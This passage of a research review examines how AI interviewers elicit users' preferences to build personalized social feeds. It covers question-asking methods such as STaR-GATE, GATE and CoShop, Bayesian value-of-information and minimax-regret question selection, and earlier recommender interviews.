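The feed interviewer is a general-purpose model following written instructions. Other researchers have trained models to ask better questions, which requires some way of scoring a question. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) scored questions by whether the conversation made an ideal answer more likely. The researchers combined everyday requests, such as one for a book recommendation, with short invented biographies, such as that of June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn, to make 25,500 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an ideal answer after seeing the biography. A smaller model that could not see the biography then held ten conversations with a simulated user who could. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained the smaller model on its questions, and repeated the process.

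After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions account for only part of this gain, and much of it came from learning to use what the user had said. When the original model wrote its answers from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of comparisons, and that advantage had disappeared by the third round. For a feed, this suggests that a good interviewer helps little if the step that writes the specification uses the conversation poorly. Training on the questions alone made the results worse, because the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking questions.

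Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, argue that learning only from the best conversation does nothing to discourage irrelevant questions. Their method also uses the worst of the ten conversations, and trains the model to favour the best one's questions over the worst one's. It trains the final answer in the same way, with a separate weight. The resulting model beat the untrained one in 83.15% of comparisons, against 73.83% for STaR-GATE. The test again used simulated users, with 10 biographies and 50 requests. GPT-4, again the judge, compared every pair of answers in both orders, which mattered because the model scored 89.90% in one order and 76.33% in the other. Dou and Liu did not count irrelevant questions, so the better final answers are only indirect evidence that the model asked fewer of them.

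Neither experiment provides much evidence about when to stop. Conversations in both lasted one to three rounds, and Andukuri and colleagues deliberately spread theirs evenly across those lengths.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, made the number of questions part of the problem. Their task was to describe a picture for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the whole description but volunteered nothing. It then wrote a final description and received this reward:

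Reward = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

During training, the assistant had 32 conversations about each picture, and the method reinforced those that recovered more than the average for that picture. This rewards good questions rather than details that any version of the assistant could have guessed.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the trained assistant's advantage did not come simply from better guessing. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who might lose patience at any point, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones.

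The trained assistants were much worse at choosing when to stop. When they could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, they asked fewer than before and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of those details on average. GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error, so we cannot assume that language models generally ask too many questions. The trained assistants' error is not very surprising, because training had fixed the number of questions and they had never practised stopping.

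Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant on real people, unlike the other three studies of asking. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request that would recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions. The assistant asked a question every turn, so only the participants decided when to stop. They gave 2.81 answers per round to the trained assistant and 4.90 to the untrained one, and the trained assistant's images were closer to the photograph. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers to them, yet its rounds took 440 seconds on average, compared with 534 for the untrained assistant. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, good questions shorten an interview even when the interviewer can't tell when to end it.

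The participants could see what was missing because they had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas the invented reader has no finished feed to compare her answers with. Every recovered detail in the picture task also brings the image closer to the photograph, so collecting details never makes the result worse. A feed interviewer trained on the same reward would learn to collect details too, but each one could remove posts that the user would have enjoyed. Its reward would instead have to depend on how much people liked the resulting posts.

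## Questions, examples and explanations for preferences not yet formed

Someone describing a photograph can look at it to answer a question, but the invented science reader often hasn't yet formed the preference she is asked about. She knows at once whether she wants astronomy, but she may need to read a few posts built around one astonishing number and a few that tell the story of a discovery before she knows which kind she prefers. An interviewer therefore has to choose the form of its questions as well as their subject, and sometimes showing or explaining something works better than asking.

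### Effort against accuracy

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), the approach on which STaR-GATE and TO-GATE build. A language model writes its own questions, chooses each one in the light of earlier answers, and then predicts the user's judgements from the transcript. A good interview, in their account, keeps the following sum low on average across users:

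α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here f is the user's own judgement of any item, such as whether they would like an article. The interview produces a specification s, and f̂(s) is the prediction the system makes from it. C is the effort the user puts into the specification, perhaps measured in minutes or words typed. A is the average difference between the predictions and the user's judgements across items. The weights α and β set how much each part matters.

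Suppose a system misjudges about 30 of every 100 posts after a four-minute interview, and about 24 after a ten-minute one. The longer interview takes six more minutes and prevents about six errors per 100 posts, so the two are equally good for a user who minds one such error as much as one minute of interview. A user who minds errors more than that is better off with the longer interview. That probably includes most people setting up a feed they will read for a year, but hardly anyone choosing a film for tonight.

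The formula takes for granted that f exists before the interview begins and that the questions leave it unchanged. Neither is always true.

GATE's three forms of question make different demands on the user:

| Form | Example | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | Whatever the user thinks of, including subjects the model would not have raised |
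| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | One general preference, for little effort |
| Generated example | Would you read this (invented) article about fusion cooking? | A verdict on a concrete case, without the reason for it |

If the invented reader turns down a made-up post about a spacecraft crossing Saturn's rings without giving a reason, she may dislike spacecraft, long posts or just that post. A yes-or-no question about space missions would be clearer, although she would have to imagine the posts herself. Users in the study could answer any form of question at whatever length they liked, so they could reply to a yes-or-no question with "yes, but nothing about dieting". The researchers first let people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed up on the user's last remark and lost track of the task, so they restricted each conversation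 to one form of question.

### Five minutes of questions

The experiment had 388 participants and three tasks. Of these participants, 183 did the recommendation task, in which the system had to learn which articles a person would want to read. The other two tasks concerned when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. They involve values that people find hard to put into words and rules that people only half know, and both problems also arise with feeds.

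Each participant spent up to five minutes on one method and then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 email addresses as test cases. For the articles, they saw the source, the title and a one-paragraph description. Some participants answered one of the three forms of question, while others described their preferences in writing. In the recommendation task, two further groups labelled real news articles, which the system picked either at random or from 15 clusters to cover a range of subjects. Each method had about 30 participants in that task.

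A June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. For each test article, it gave a probability that the participant would say yes. The main measure, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the answer the participant actually chose. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the participant says yes and 0.2 if they say no. The researchers calculated how much p(correct) had improved after each minute of interaction, compared with the model's guess without any interaction, then took the area under the resulting curve. If two methods both end up 0.10 better than that guess, the one that got there in the first minute scores higher than the one that took all five minutes.

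On this measure, open questions did significantly better than every other method for articles and email addresses. For the bread task, they did about as well as written descriptions, with no significant difference. All three forms did significantly better than no interaction for articles and bread, but only generated examples did for email addresses. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and found yes-or-no questions and examples especially easy.

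The written descriptions of email addresses made the predictions slightly worse than no description did. That could be noise, but some people wrote rules they didn't follow. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

The main measure rewards speed, which suits a five-minute study better than a feed that someone will use for months, where final accuracy matters more. At the end of the five minutes, the question methods still generally led, but the difference was not always significant. The researchers conclude that questions reach a good result sooner and then level off.

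A recommender also needs to put items in the right order, and p(correct) can rise without any improvement in the order. If someone likes 12 of the 16 articles and the model gives every article a probability of 0.5, the average p(correct) is 0.5. If the interview reveals only that this person likes most things, and the model raises every probability to 0.7, the average rises to 0.6, although the model still can't tell the 12 liked articles from the other four. The researchers also reported AUROC, which measures how often a liked item scores above a disliked one. The gains in AUROC were smaller, particularly for open questions, and varied more, so significance was harder to establish. They attribute this partly to the model's poor calibration. The evidence that interviews help a system learn about people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help it rank items.

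The model is also old, and newer ones ask better questions and make better predictions. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to the later GPT-4o, open questions still did better than every other method for articles, though not for email addresses. A stronger model might also learn more from a user's written description, so the lead of open questions over written descriptions could have grown or shrunk since.

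In one test, Mixtral, an open model, predicted people's tastes about as well as GPT-4 but tended to get stuck on one topic, even though it had been prompted to prefer breadth to depth. A participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and more than ten questions later the model was still asking about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as a way to build resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness".

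The study also provides evidence about the illusion of explanatory depth, which had been applied to taste only by analogy. Participants rated how fully they had covered their preferences, judged the test cases, and then rated their coverage again. Among those who had written descriptions of their taste in articles, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 on a 7-point scale. The second question asked specifically about the issues that the test articles raised, so the change in wording may explain part of the drop. Even so, this result is much more relevant to feeds than findings about how well people understand objects such as can openers.

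### When there is nothing to report

Better questions help people report preferences they already have. If someone has never thought about a feature of the posts they read, the interview has to help them form a view of it, a process known as preference construction. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that assistants should not treat every user as an expert who only needs to be asked. Their user model, CoPref, sorts features into three kinds by what a person needs to form a preference.

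| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example for the invented reader |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Whether a post is about astronomy |
| Experience | Examples | Whether a post tells the story of a discovery |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether a finding comes from a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed |

The terms search, experience and credence qualities come from information economics, where they describe how buyers judge what they buy. A buyer can check a search quality, such as the colour of a shirt, before paying. They can judge an experience quality, such as the taste of a meal, only by trying it. They may remain unsure about a credence quality, such as whether a food supplement does any good, even after using the product.

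The classification depends on the person as well as the feature. An astronomer would already have an opinion about preprints. The invented reader wouldn't, and rephrasing the question wouldn't give her one. The interviewer needs to explain what a preprint is and why it might matter, perhaps by telling her that some of the surprising results she enjoys will turn out to be wrong.

Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. The survey asked about ten features, such as price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each one, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help could then answer again. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%.

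Those figures are generous, because the researchers counted any text in the answer box as a preference, even an answer like "crew neck, I suppose". No comparison group got a second chance to answer without help, and nobody had to choose an actual sweater, so the study can't show how many of these preferences would have lasted until a purchase. The two percentages also don't show that examples work better than explanations, because participants chose their own kind of help and presumably asked for explanations of the more technical features. The participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. Still, the survey shows that people will admit they don't know what they want if the form lets them. The feed interview's "no preference" option is for people who don't care, whereas someone who asks for examples might care a lot.

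### Testing assistants on users who are still learning

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which assistants help simulated users choose clothes, films or books. Each domain has 100 users, modelled on real people's purchases and ratings. The target is the last item that the real person bought or rated at least 4 out of 5. A session has four steps:

1. The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns. It may ask 20 questions and show ten items.
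2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly.
3. It recommends five items.
4. The user picks one, relying only on the preferences they have formed by then.

The assistant succeeds if the user picks the target. A language model generates the user's replies, but a separate record tracks which preferences the user has formed. The assistant can add an experience feature to that record by describing an item that illustrates the feature. Showing the item without mentioning the feature does not change the record.

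The benchmark sorts features using each person's history. If someone buys black clothes far more often than expected from the catalogue, colour counts as a search feature for them. A choice they make about as often as expected becomes an experience feature, and a rare one becomes a credence feature. This is a rough substitute for asking, since people may buy black out of habit without noticing, or know exactly what they think of sequins and never buy any. In the clothing domain, the average user has about 6 search features, 21 experience features and 9 credence features, so an assistant that only asks questions can discover roughly a sixth of the user's preferences.

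None of the five models tested got more than 56% of users to their target in any domain. GPT-5.2 reached that figure for clothes but only 21% for films and 6% for books, where the best scores were 46% and 20%. The models could search well enough, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of a user's preferences at the start. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when direct questions were enough for every feature, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

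The transcripts suggest why. The models asked questions and showed items, but none explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said clearly. Assistants also tended to describe items by the features the user had mentioned, which taught the user nothing new. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. When GPT-4.1 mini had access to the person's past ratings or purchases, its average fell to 24%, which suggests that a platform's records may not be able to replace the conversation.

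Newer models have since overtaken the five models, so 56% doesn't show how well the best assistant could do now. As of the end of October 2026, the public package for running CoShop listed no scores for newer models. Its standard simulated user is also Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas the published results used gpt-oss-120b, so a new score could differ partly because of the change in simulated user.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a separate benchmark, provides some later evidence, although its five models are not recent either. Its simulated users shop and book travel, and some of their preferences form only when the assistant mentions the relevant feature. For instance, a runner who didn't know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates might want them after hearing about a pair that has them. General questions don't reveal these preferences, which the benchmark calls "triggered". In the shopping tasks, the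 models scored between 0.09 and 0.23 out of 1 on triggered preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on firm requirements that the user already had but hadn't stated.

A second prompt told the models to check before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted. GPT-5.1's score on triggered shopping preferences rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at about 0.22. That is not very surprising, because an assistant that notices its uncertainty will usually ask a question, and questions don't work for these preferences.

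*AcCoRD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both domains, but its figures support this only for shopping. In the travel tasks, three of the five models did slightly worse on requests that no available option could satisfy than on triggered preferences. The shopping scores depend on only about 35 triggered preferences across 100 scenarios, and some are odd. For example, one simulated shopper wants a 19-serving tub of protein powder only after the assistant mentions that size.

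Both benchmarks fix what the user will end up wanting before the conversation starts. A CoShop user's preferences appear one at a time, and each one matches a target product. Seeing a green jumper can teach this user that they want the grey one with ribbed cuffs, but it can never make them want the green one. The real person may not have cared about the cuffs and might have been just as happy with many other jumpers, yet an assistant that recommends one of those fails. Fixing the target makes scoring possible, but it also means that CoShop can't detect an assistant that talks people into things, because nothing the assistant says can change what its users end up wanting. A feed has even less of a fixed target, since it needs a good set of posts every day rather than one correct post.

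Simulated users still have some use here. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues repeated their comparison with a language model playing the participants, the methods that did better were generally the same as in the human experiment for articles and email addresses, though not for the moral questions. But those simulated participants answered from a fixed biography or rule. Simulating preferences that form during the conversation would require a theory of how they form, and CoPref provides only a simple one.

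### Whether the interviewer creates what it records

Popowski and colleagues report that participants in the feed study often echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and that some copied and pasted them. The transcript doesn't show whether someone who pastes "share practical clinical tips" does so because it says exactly what they mean, or because they have no view and take the nearest phrase.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the interview had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of participants who said yes after answering the model's questions with the share who said yes after only writing a description. The two shares were similar, and the researchers concluded that it had not.

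The comparison can rule out a large shift in one direction, but individual changes can cancel out. Suppose 15 of 30 people would say yes to an article about black holes. Interviews then put five of them off the subject and interest five of the others. Half the group would still say yes, although a third have changed their answer. No participant judged the articles both before and after the interview, so the data can't show these changes.

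The groups were also small. For articles, 30 people wrote descriptions and 92 answered one of the three forms of question. If about half of each group liked a given article, the two shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A consistent shift across all 16 articles would be easier to detect, but there is no reason to expect one from an interviewer that focused on science with one person and cooking with another.

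The Bluesky experiment gives some evidence that an interview changes how people judge posts. People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings, even to the feed based on their original description, than people who had only rewritten their description, perhaps because the interview made them fussier.

An interviewer can change what the user enjoys or record a preference the user doesn't have, and both look like influence. When the invented reader typed "comparisons, I guess", she still enjoyed posts with figures as much as before, and only the specification was wrong. A comparison of later judgements, like the one in the GATE study, would show no shift in her case and so miss the error.

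A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would vary the suggestions at random. The interviewer could offer half the users fun facts as an example of a good post and the other half stories about scientists, then have everyone rate the same mixture of posts without knowing which feed they came from. If neither answers nor ratings depended on the suggestion, copying would be a harmless way to save typing. If answers changed with the suggestion but ratings didn't, the interviewer would be filling specifications with false preferences. If ratings changed too, the interviewer would be changing people's tastes.

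A change of taste can be harmless. The invented reader may not have wanted octopuses until the interviewer mentioned animals, and she is no worse off for liking them. But it matters who chooses the suggestions. The feed interviewer may suggest only kinds of post that are common on the network, which already steers people towards those kinds. A company could use the same method to steer them towards whatever keeps them scrolling or whatever advertisers prefer, and the resulting specification would appear to be in the user's own words.

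### Why suggest anything, and how to do it carefully

Popowski and colleagues argue against the obvious remedy of asking only open questions and suggesting nothing. In their view, people's preferences often form during the interaction anyway, and good suggestions reduce the effort, bring up aspects the user hasn't considered and make trade-offs concrete. Some of their participants edited the interviewer's options instead of simply accepting them, and others reacted against them, which can be just as informative. For example, someone who recoils at "sharper roasts and mild profanity" learns something about the feed they want.

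When people write in an empty box, they fall back on the topics they have learned to ask for from using feed tools, so removing the suggestions would still leave their answers influenced by those tools.

Plain open questions did best on articles in the GATE results, but this may not hold for other kinds of preference. The article test was largely about which subjects people like to read about, and most people can name their hobbies without help. Participants also reported that the questions raised fewer new considerations for articles than for the bread and email tasks. Suggestions probably matter less for topics than for qualities such as tone, about which people have less to say unaided.

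Popowski and colleagues propose that the system present its suggestions as provisional and, before doing anything consequential, let users change what they said earlier, weigh options against each other and see actual examples. Their own system lets users correct the specification before it builds the feed, but not after they have seen the result. Users can catch misunderstandings this way, such as a ban on all biology. They are much less likely to catch a preference they adopted ten minutes earlier, because the sentence will still look familiar and reasonable. Reading actual posts is a better test, and users need to be able to change the specification afterwards.

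The order of questions could help too. An interviewer might first ask the invented reader what makes a science post enjoyable, and offer options only after she answers, including some that conflict with each other. The specification could then record what she said unprompted separately from what she picked from the options. Posts that match her own words would get full credit. A preference she had only picked could break ties, but it could not exclude any posts until she had seen some and confirmed it.

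## Choosing the next question by calculation

Most of the interviewers described so far rely on a language model's judgement to choose each question. In an older approach, the system calculates which question to ask. It keeps a numerical estimate of what the user wants, scores each question by how the possible answers would change that estimate, and asks the one with the highest score. The choice depends heavily on what the score measures.

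### Weights, a prior and an update

The calculation starts from a list of features that a post may have, such as being about astronomy or being a joke. For a post x, φ(x) is a row of numbers, with 1 for each feature the post has and 0 for each one it lacks. A second row, θ, holds the user's preference weights, one for each feature. The value of the post to the user is

u(x) = θ · φ(x)

which is the sum of the weights for the features that the post has.

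The system doesn't know θ. It begins with a prior, p(θ), which gives a probability to every possible set of weights before the user has said anything. It also needs an answer model, p(y | q, θ), the probability that a user with weights θ would give answer y to question q. For a choice between two posts, a and b, the usual answer model is named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(user picks a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

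If the posts are worth the same, this gives 50%. If a is worth 1 more than b, it gives 73%, and if a is worth 3 more, 95%. Once the user has answered, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

p(θ | y, q) ∝ p(y | q, θ) × p(θ)

Weights that predicted the answer well gain probability, and weights that predicted it badly lose some.

Suppose the system considers only two possibilities for the invented science reader and gives each a probability of 50%. Either a fun fact is worth 1 more to her than news of a paper, or it is worth 1 less. The system shows her a post of each kind and she picks the fun fact. She had a 73% chance of making that choice under the first possibility and a 27% chance under the second, so the probability of the first rises from 50% to 73%. If she picks the fun fact from another pair, it rises to 88%. It is sensible that the system doesn't treat one choice as final, because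 she may just have liked that particular post.

### Information and value

One way to score a question is by how much uncertainty its answer should remove. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H[θ] = −Σ p(θ) × log₂ p(θ)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

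EIG(q) = H[θ] − Σ p(y | q) × H[θ | y, q], summed over the possible answers y

The expected value of information instead measures how much the answer should improve what the user gets. If U(f, θ) is the value of feed f to a user with weights θ, then

EVOI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × max E[U(f, θ) | y, q] − max E[U(f, θ)]

Both maximums range over the feeds the system could show. The first part is the average value of the best feed after the user answers, and the second is the value of the best feed the system could choose without asking.

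The two scores can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Suppose the invented reader had typed "posts about science and chess". The system assigns an 80% probability to her wanting depth and 20% to her wanting light entertainment. Choosing correctly between these is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0. The system also assigns 50% each to her preferring joking or factual chess posts, but the inventory contains no chess posts. Assume she would answer a question about either preference clearly and truthfully.

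The chess question would remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The depth question would remove 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.72 bits. A system that maximises information gain therefore asks about chess, then shows her the same feed whatever she says. Without asking anything, the system would choose depth and expect a value of 0.8. Asking about chess doesn't change that value, but asking about depth raises it to 1, so a system that maximises the value of information asks about depth.

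Information gain still has practical advantages. It needs no estimate of what each feed is worth. A social network's posts also change every day, so the answer about jokes will become useful if chess posts appear next week. A reasonable compromise is to calculate value over the kinds of post the network usually carries and ignore preferences that don't bear on any likely post.

Unreliable answers widen the gap between the two scores. Suppose the depth question confuses her, and her answer matches her real preference only 75% of the time. If she says "light", the probability that she wants light entertainment rises from 20% to 43%, so the system should still choose depth. The question still yields about 0.12 bits, but its value is zero because neither answer can change the feed. With these figures, the question is worth asking only if her answers are right more than 80% of the time. An answer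 as tentative as "comparisons, I guess" is probably less reliable than that.

The value of information also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions, unlike prompting a model to check whether the user has said enough. If answering each question takes effort worth 0.05 to the user, a system that is 80% sure how much depth the user wants should ask about it, because asking would gain 0.2. Once the system is 97% sure, asking would gain only 0.03, so it should build the feed.

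This rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early. Suppose a batch of long stories about failed experiments would add 1 to the reader's enjoyment if she likes stories and doesn't mind length, and subtract 1 otherwise. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. Without asking anything, the system should leave the batch out, because including it would lose 0.5 on average. If it asks about one condition and the answer is yes, the expected value of including the batch rises only to 0. If the answer is no, the system should still leave the batch out, so neither question has any value alone. Asking both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time both answers are yes and the system can include the batch for a gain of 1.

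Planning several questions ahead avoids this mistake, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. There are already 360,360 ways to choose five questions in order from a list of 15, before counting the different answers.

### Minimax regret

Both scores depend on the prior, and a new service may have no good reason to say 80% and not 60%. Minimax regret does without one. It keeps a set Θ of all the weights that are consistent with the answers so far, without saying which are more probable. The regret of showing feed f is what the user loses by not getting the best feed g for their actual weights:

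Regret(f, θ) = max U(g, θ) − U(f, θ)

The system finds the largest regret that each feed could cause, and shows the feed for which that figure is smallest:

MMR(Θ) = min over f of (max over θ in Θ of Regret(f, θ))

For each question it could ask, the system calculates what the minimax regret (MMR) would be after each possible answer. It scores the question by the highest of these values, then asks the question with the lowest score.

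Suppose the system could also show the reader a mixed feed, worth 0.6 whether she wants depth or entertainment. Either pure feed could cost her 1, but the mixture can cost her only 0.4, so minimax regret chooses the mixture. A system that trusted its 80% would show the depth feed, which it expects to be worth 0.8. The three criteria then score the questions as follows:

| Criterion | Depth question | Chess question |
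|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected value of information | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fall in minimax regret | 0.4 | 0 |

The mixed feed is a sensible precaution if the 80% is a guess, but ignoring that figure wastes useful information if it comes from thousands of similar users. This simple form of minimax regret also treats every answer as correct, so one mistaken answer removes the user's real preferences from Θ. A Bayesian system can recover from the mistake after a few more answers.

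This theory is older than language models. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) traces it to work on adaptive utility elicitation such as Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) and Boutilier (2002), which chose questions to reduce either regret or uncertainty about utility. Boutilier treats the whole interview as a planning problem in which the user's preferences are a hidden state, questions are actions and answers are observations.

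### Restaurants and parking

Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004) faced a real version of the chess problem in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*. Their Adaptive Place Advisor talked with people to help them choose among about 1,900 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. When more than three restaurants matched the user's requirements, it asked about another of seven attributes, such as cuisine, price or parking. When none matched, it proposed dropping a requirement. When one to three matched, it suggested them one at a time.

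The system asked first about the attribute with the highest importance weight for that user, and proposed dropping the least important requirement first. When a user accepted a restaurant, the system raised the weights of the attributes they had specified and the probabilities of the values they had chosen. The designers considered choosing attributes by an entropy measure but decided against it. A question about parking might divide the restaurants evenly, but it matters little to someone who hasn't yet chosen a cuisine or a part of town. They also worried that the order of questions would change for no visible reason as restaurants opened and closed.

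In the experiment, 24 people used the system for about 15 conversations each. For 13 of them, the system learned from each conversation, and for the other 11 it kept its default settings. Over the series, the average conversation fell from 8.7 exchanges to 5.5 in the first group and rose from 7.6 to 10.3 in the second. Average time fell from 181 seconds to 96 in the first group and rose from 132 to 152 in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the system or in the trend in how often they accepted its first suggestion.

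The study shows that remembering a user shortens later conversations. It doesn't show that importance is the best guide to choosing questions, because both versions used it. The value of information is high only when a preference both matters and is uncertain, and importance covers only the first condition. Cuisine may matter a lot to someone who always eats Italian food, but the system can already predict their answer, so asking again gains almost nothing.

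### Asking about films

Other interviews ask for opinions of particular items, so nobody has to list features. Koren, Lempel and Golbandi (2013), in *Bootstrapping recommender system and method*, a patent granted to Yahoo's researchers, describe how to build such an interview from past ratings:

1. Start with all past users in one group.
2. For each candidate film, divide the group into those who liked it, those who disliked it and those who never rated it.
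3. Predict each film's rating in each subgroup from the subgroup's average, and measure the error against actual ratings.
4. Choose the film whose division gives the smallest error, then repeat the process within each subgroup.

The error measure is the root mean square error, √(Σ(r − r̂)² / n), where r is an actual rating, r̂ the prediction and n the number of ratings. The result is a decision tree. In the patent's example, every new user first gives an opinion of *The Royal Tenenbaums*, and those who like it are then asked about *Armageddon*. The system works out every path in advance, so the interview requires no calculation.

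Groups shrink as the tree gets deeper, so their averages become unreliable. The patent's method pulls each average towards that of the larger group above it, and a constant, for example 200, sets how strongly. If 50 users in a small group give a film an average of 5 stars, and the larger group's figure is 3.5, the prediction is (50 × 5 + 200 × 3.5) / 250, or 3.8.

Prediction error is a different target from either of the scores above. Learning whether a user plays chess does not reduce it if the catalogue has no chess films, unless chess players also share other tastes. But it counts an error on a film the system would never recommend as much as an error on one near the top of the list.

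A more practical problem is that most people haven't seen most films. Sun, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation*, found that trees asking about one film at a time often send more than 80% of users down the "unknown" branch at each step. They put up to four films on a screen, so that a user would probably know at least one. In a test with 76 people, one like-or-dislike question took 4.4 seconds on average, and a screen of four took 10.4 seconds. Predictions improved more per screen than they did per question in the single-question tree, but the differences were small. On one standard set of film ratings, every method's error stayed between about 0.916 and 0.928 stars.

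Posts avoid this problem because the invented reader can read an unfamiliar post in a few seconds and say whether she likes it. But the tree relies on many past users having rated the same item, and most posts are too new to have enough ratings.

In *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler had users compare sets of films instead. Their system first analyses past ratings for latent factors, hidden dimensions that explain why people's ratings differ. One factor might roughly separate light action films from dark, serious ones, but nobody has to name it. For each of the five most important factors, the system shows a set of well-known films that score low and a set that score high. It picks films that are close to average on the other factors, so that the choice mostly reflects the factor being tested. The user picks a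 set or says they don't care, and after five choices the system recommends the films nearest to the user's resulting position on these factors.

Thirty-five people tried this method alongside a list of popular films, a manual search, and an automatic recommender that had asked them to rate ten films. They rated how well the results fitted their interests on a 7-point scale. This method scored 5.54, the manual search 6.17, the automatic recommender 4.71 and the popular films 4.57, but this method's score differed significantly only from that of the popular films. Participants rated this method at 5.94 for use when they had no particular search in mind, significantly above all three alternatives. This is encouraging for feeds, which people often open without looking for anything.

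However, this interview is not adaptive, because everyone gets the same five factors in the same order. A fixed order would lose nothing if tastes on different factors were unrelated, since an answer about one would not change the uncertainty about the rest. Adapting the questions helps when preferences on different factors are correlated.

### Letting a language model supply the features

The calculations need a list of features, a prior and questions in ordinary language. Researchers once had to write all of these for each subject. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave most of the work to GPT-4 in a system called OPEN, which learns what articles a person would like to read:

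1. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The system sets a prior in which the average weight of every feature is zero, but the weights of important features vary more between people.
3. It draws many sample sets of weights from the prior, called personas. Each is one guess at what the user might be like.
4. It considers every comparison between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. With ten features, there are 990 distinct comparisons.
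5. GPT-4 turns the comparison into a question and invents an example article for each option.
6. The user picks an option. Personas that predicted the choice gain weight, and the system draws a fresh set around them.

To predict which of two real articles the user would prefer, GPT-4 marks the features of each one and the personas supply the weights.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. As in the GATE study, predictions scored higher if they improved early in the interview. The full system did best. Its calculated comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 wrote from a prompt, when the prediction method was the same. The personas also predicted better than GPT-4 did from the transcript, when both used the calculated comparisons.

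The researchers also tested removing the wording step, so that people read the raw lists of features. People were then significantly worse at expressing their preferences, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

When GPT-4 made the predictions, the open questions that had done best on articles in the GATE study did much better than either kind of comparison. But OPEN's comparisons did better still when OPEN calculated the predictions itself. So OPEN's advantage over the prompted interviewer comes largely from how it uses the answers, and its questions may well be less informative than open ones. The obvious combination is open questions with calculated predictions, but OPEN does not allow this because its answer model covers only a choice between two options.

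The participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but predictions from these rankings were less accurate than those from the weights OPEN had learned. The invented reader can easily say she cares more about plain language than astronomy, but she would find it much harder to say how many astronomy posts one page of jargon is worth. Ranking posts depends on trade-offs of that kind.

### Learning what goes together

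OPEN's prior treats the weights as unrelated, so before any answers, it assumes that readers who like plain language are no more or less likely than others to like fun facts. Suppose a platform has complete profiles of 100 earlier science readers. Sixty want plain language, and 50 of those also prefer fun facts. Of the other 40, only 10 prefer fun facts. Using these profiles, the system estimates a 60% chance that a new reader prefers fun facts before asking her anything. If she asks for plain language, it can raise that estimate to 83% without a second question.

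*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes an interviewer based on this idea, for assistants that adapt how they explain things. Before any interview, the system learns from complete profiles how preferences correlate, using little more than linear regression. During an interview, it asks about the preference that is most informative about the rest, updates its estimate of the user, and repeats this up to five times. It then predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. In one example, the system asks a user who rejects a conversational tone whether they want formal definitions, whereas it would have asked about humour if the user had welcomed that tone.

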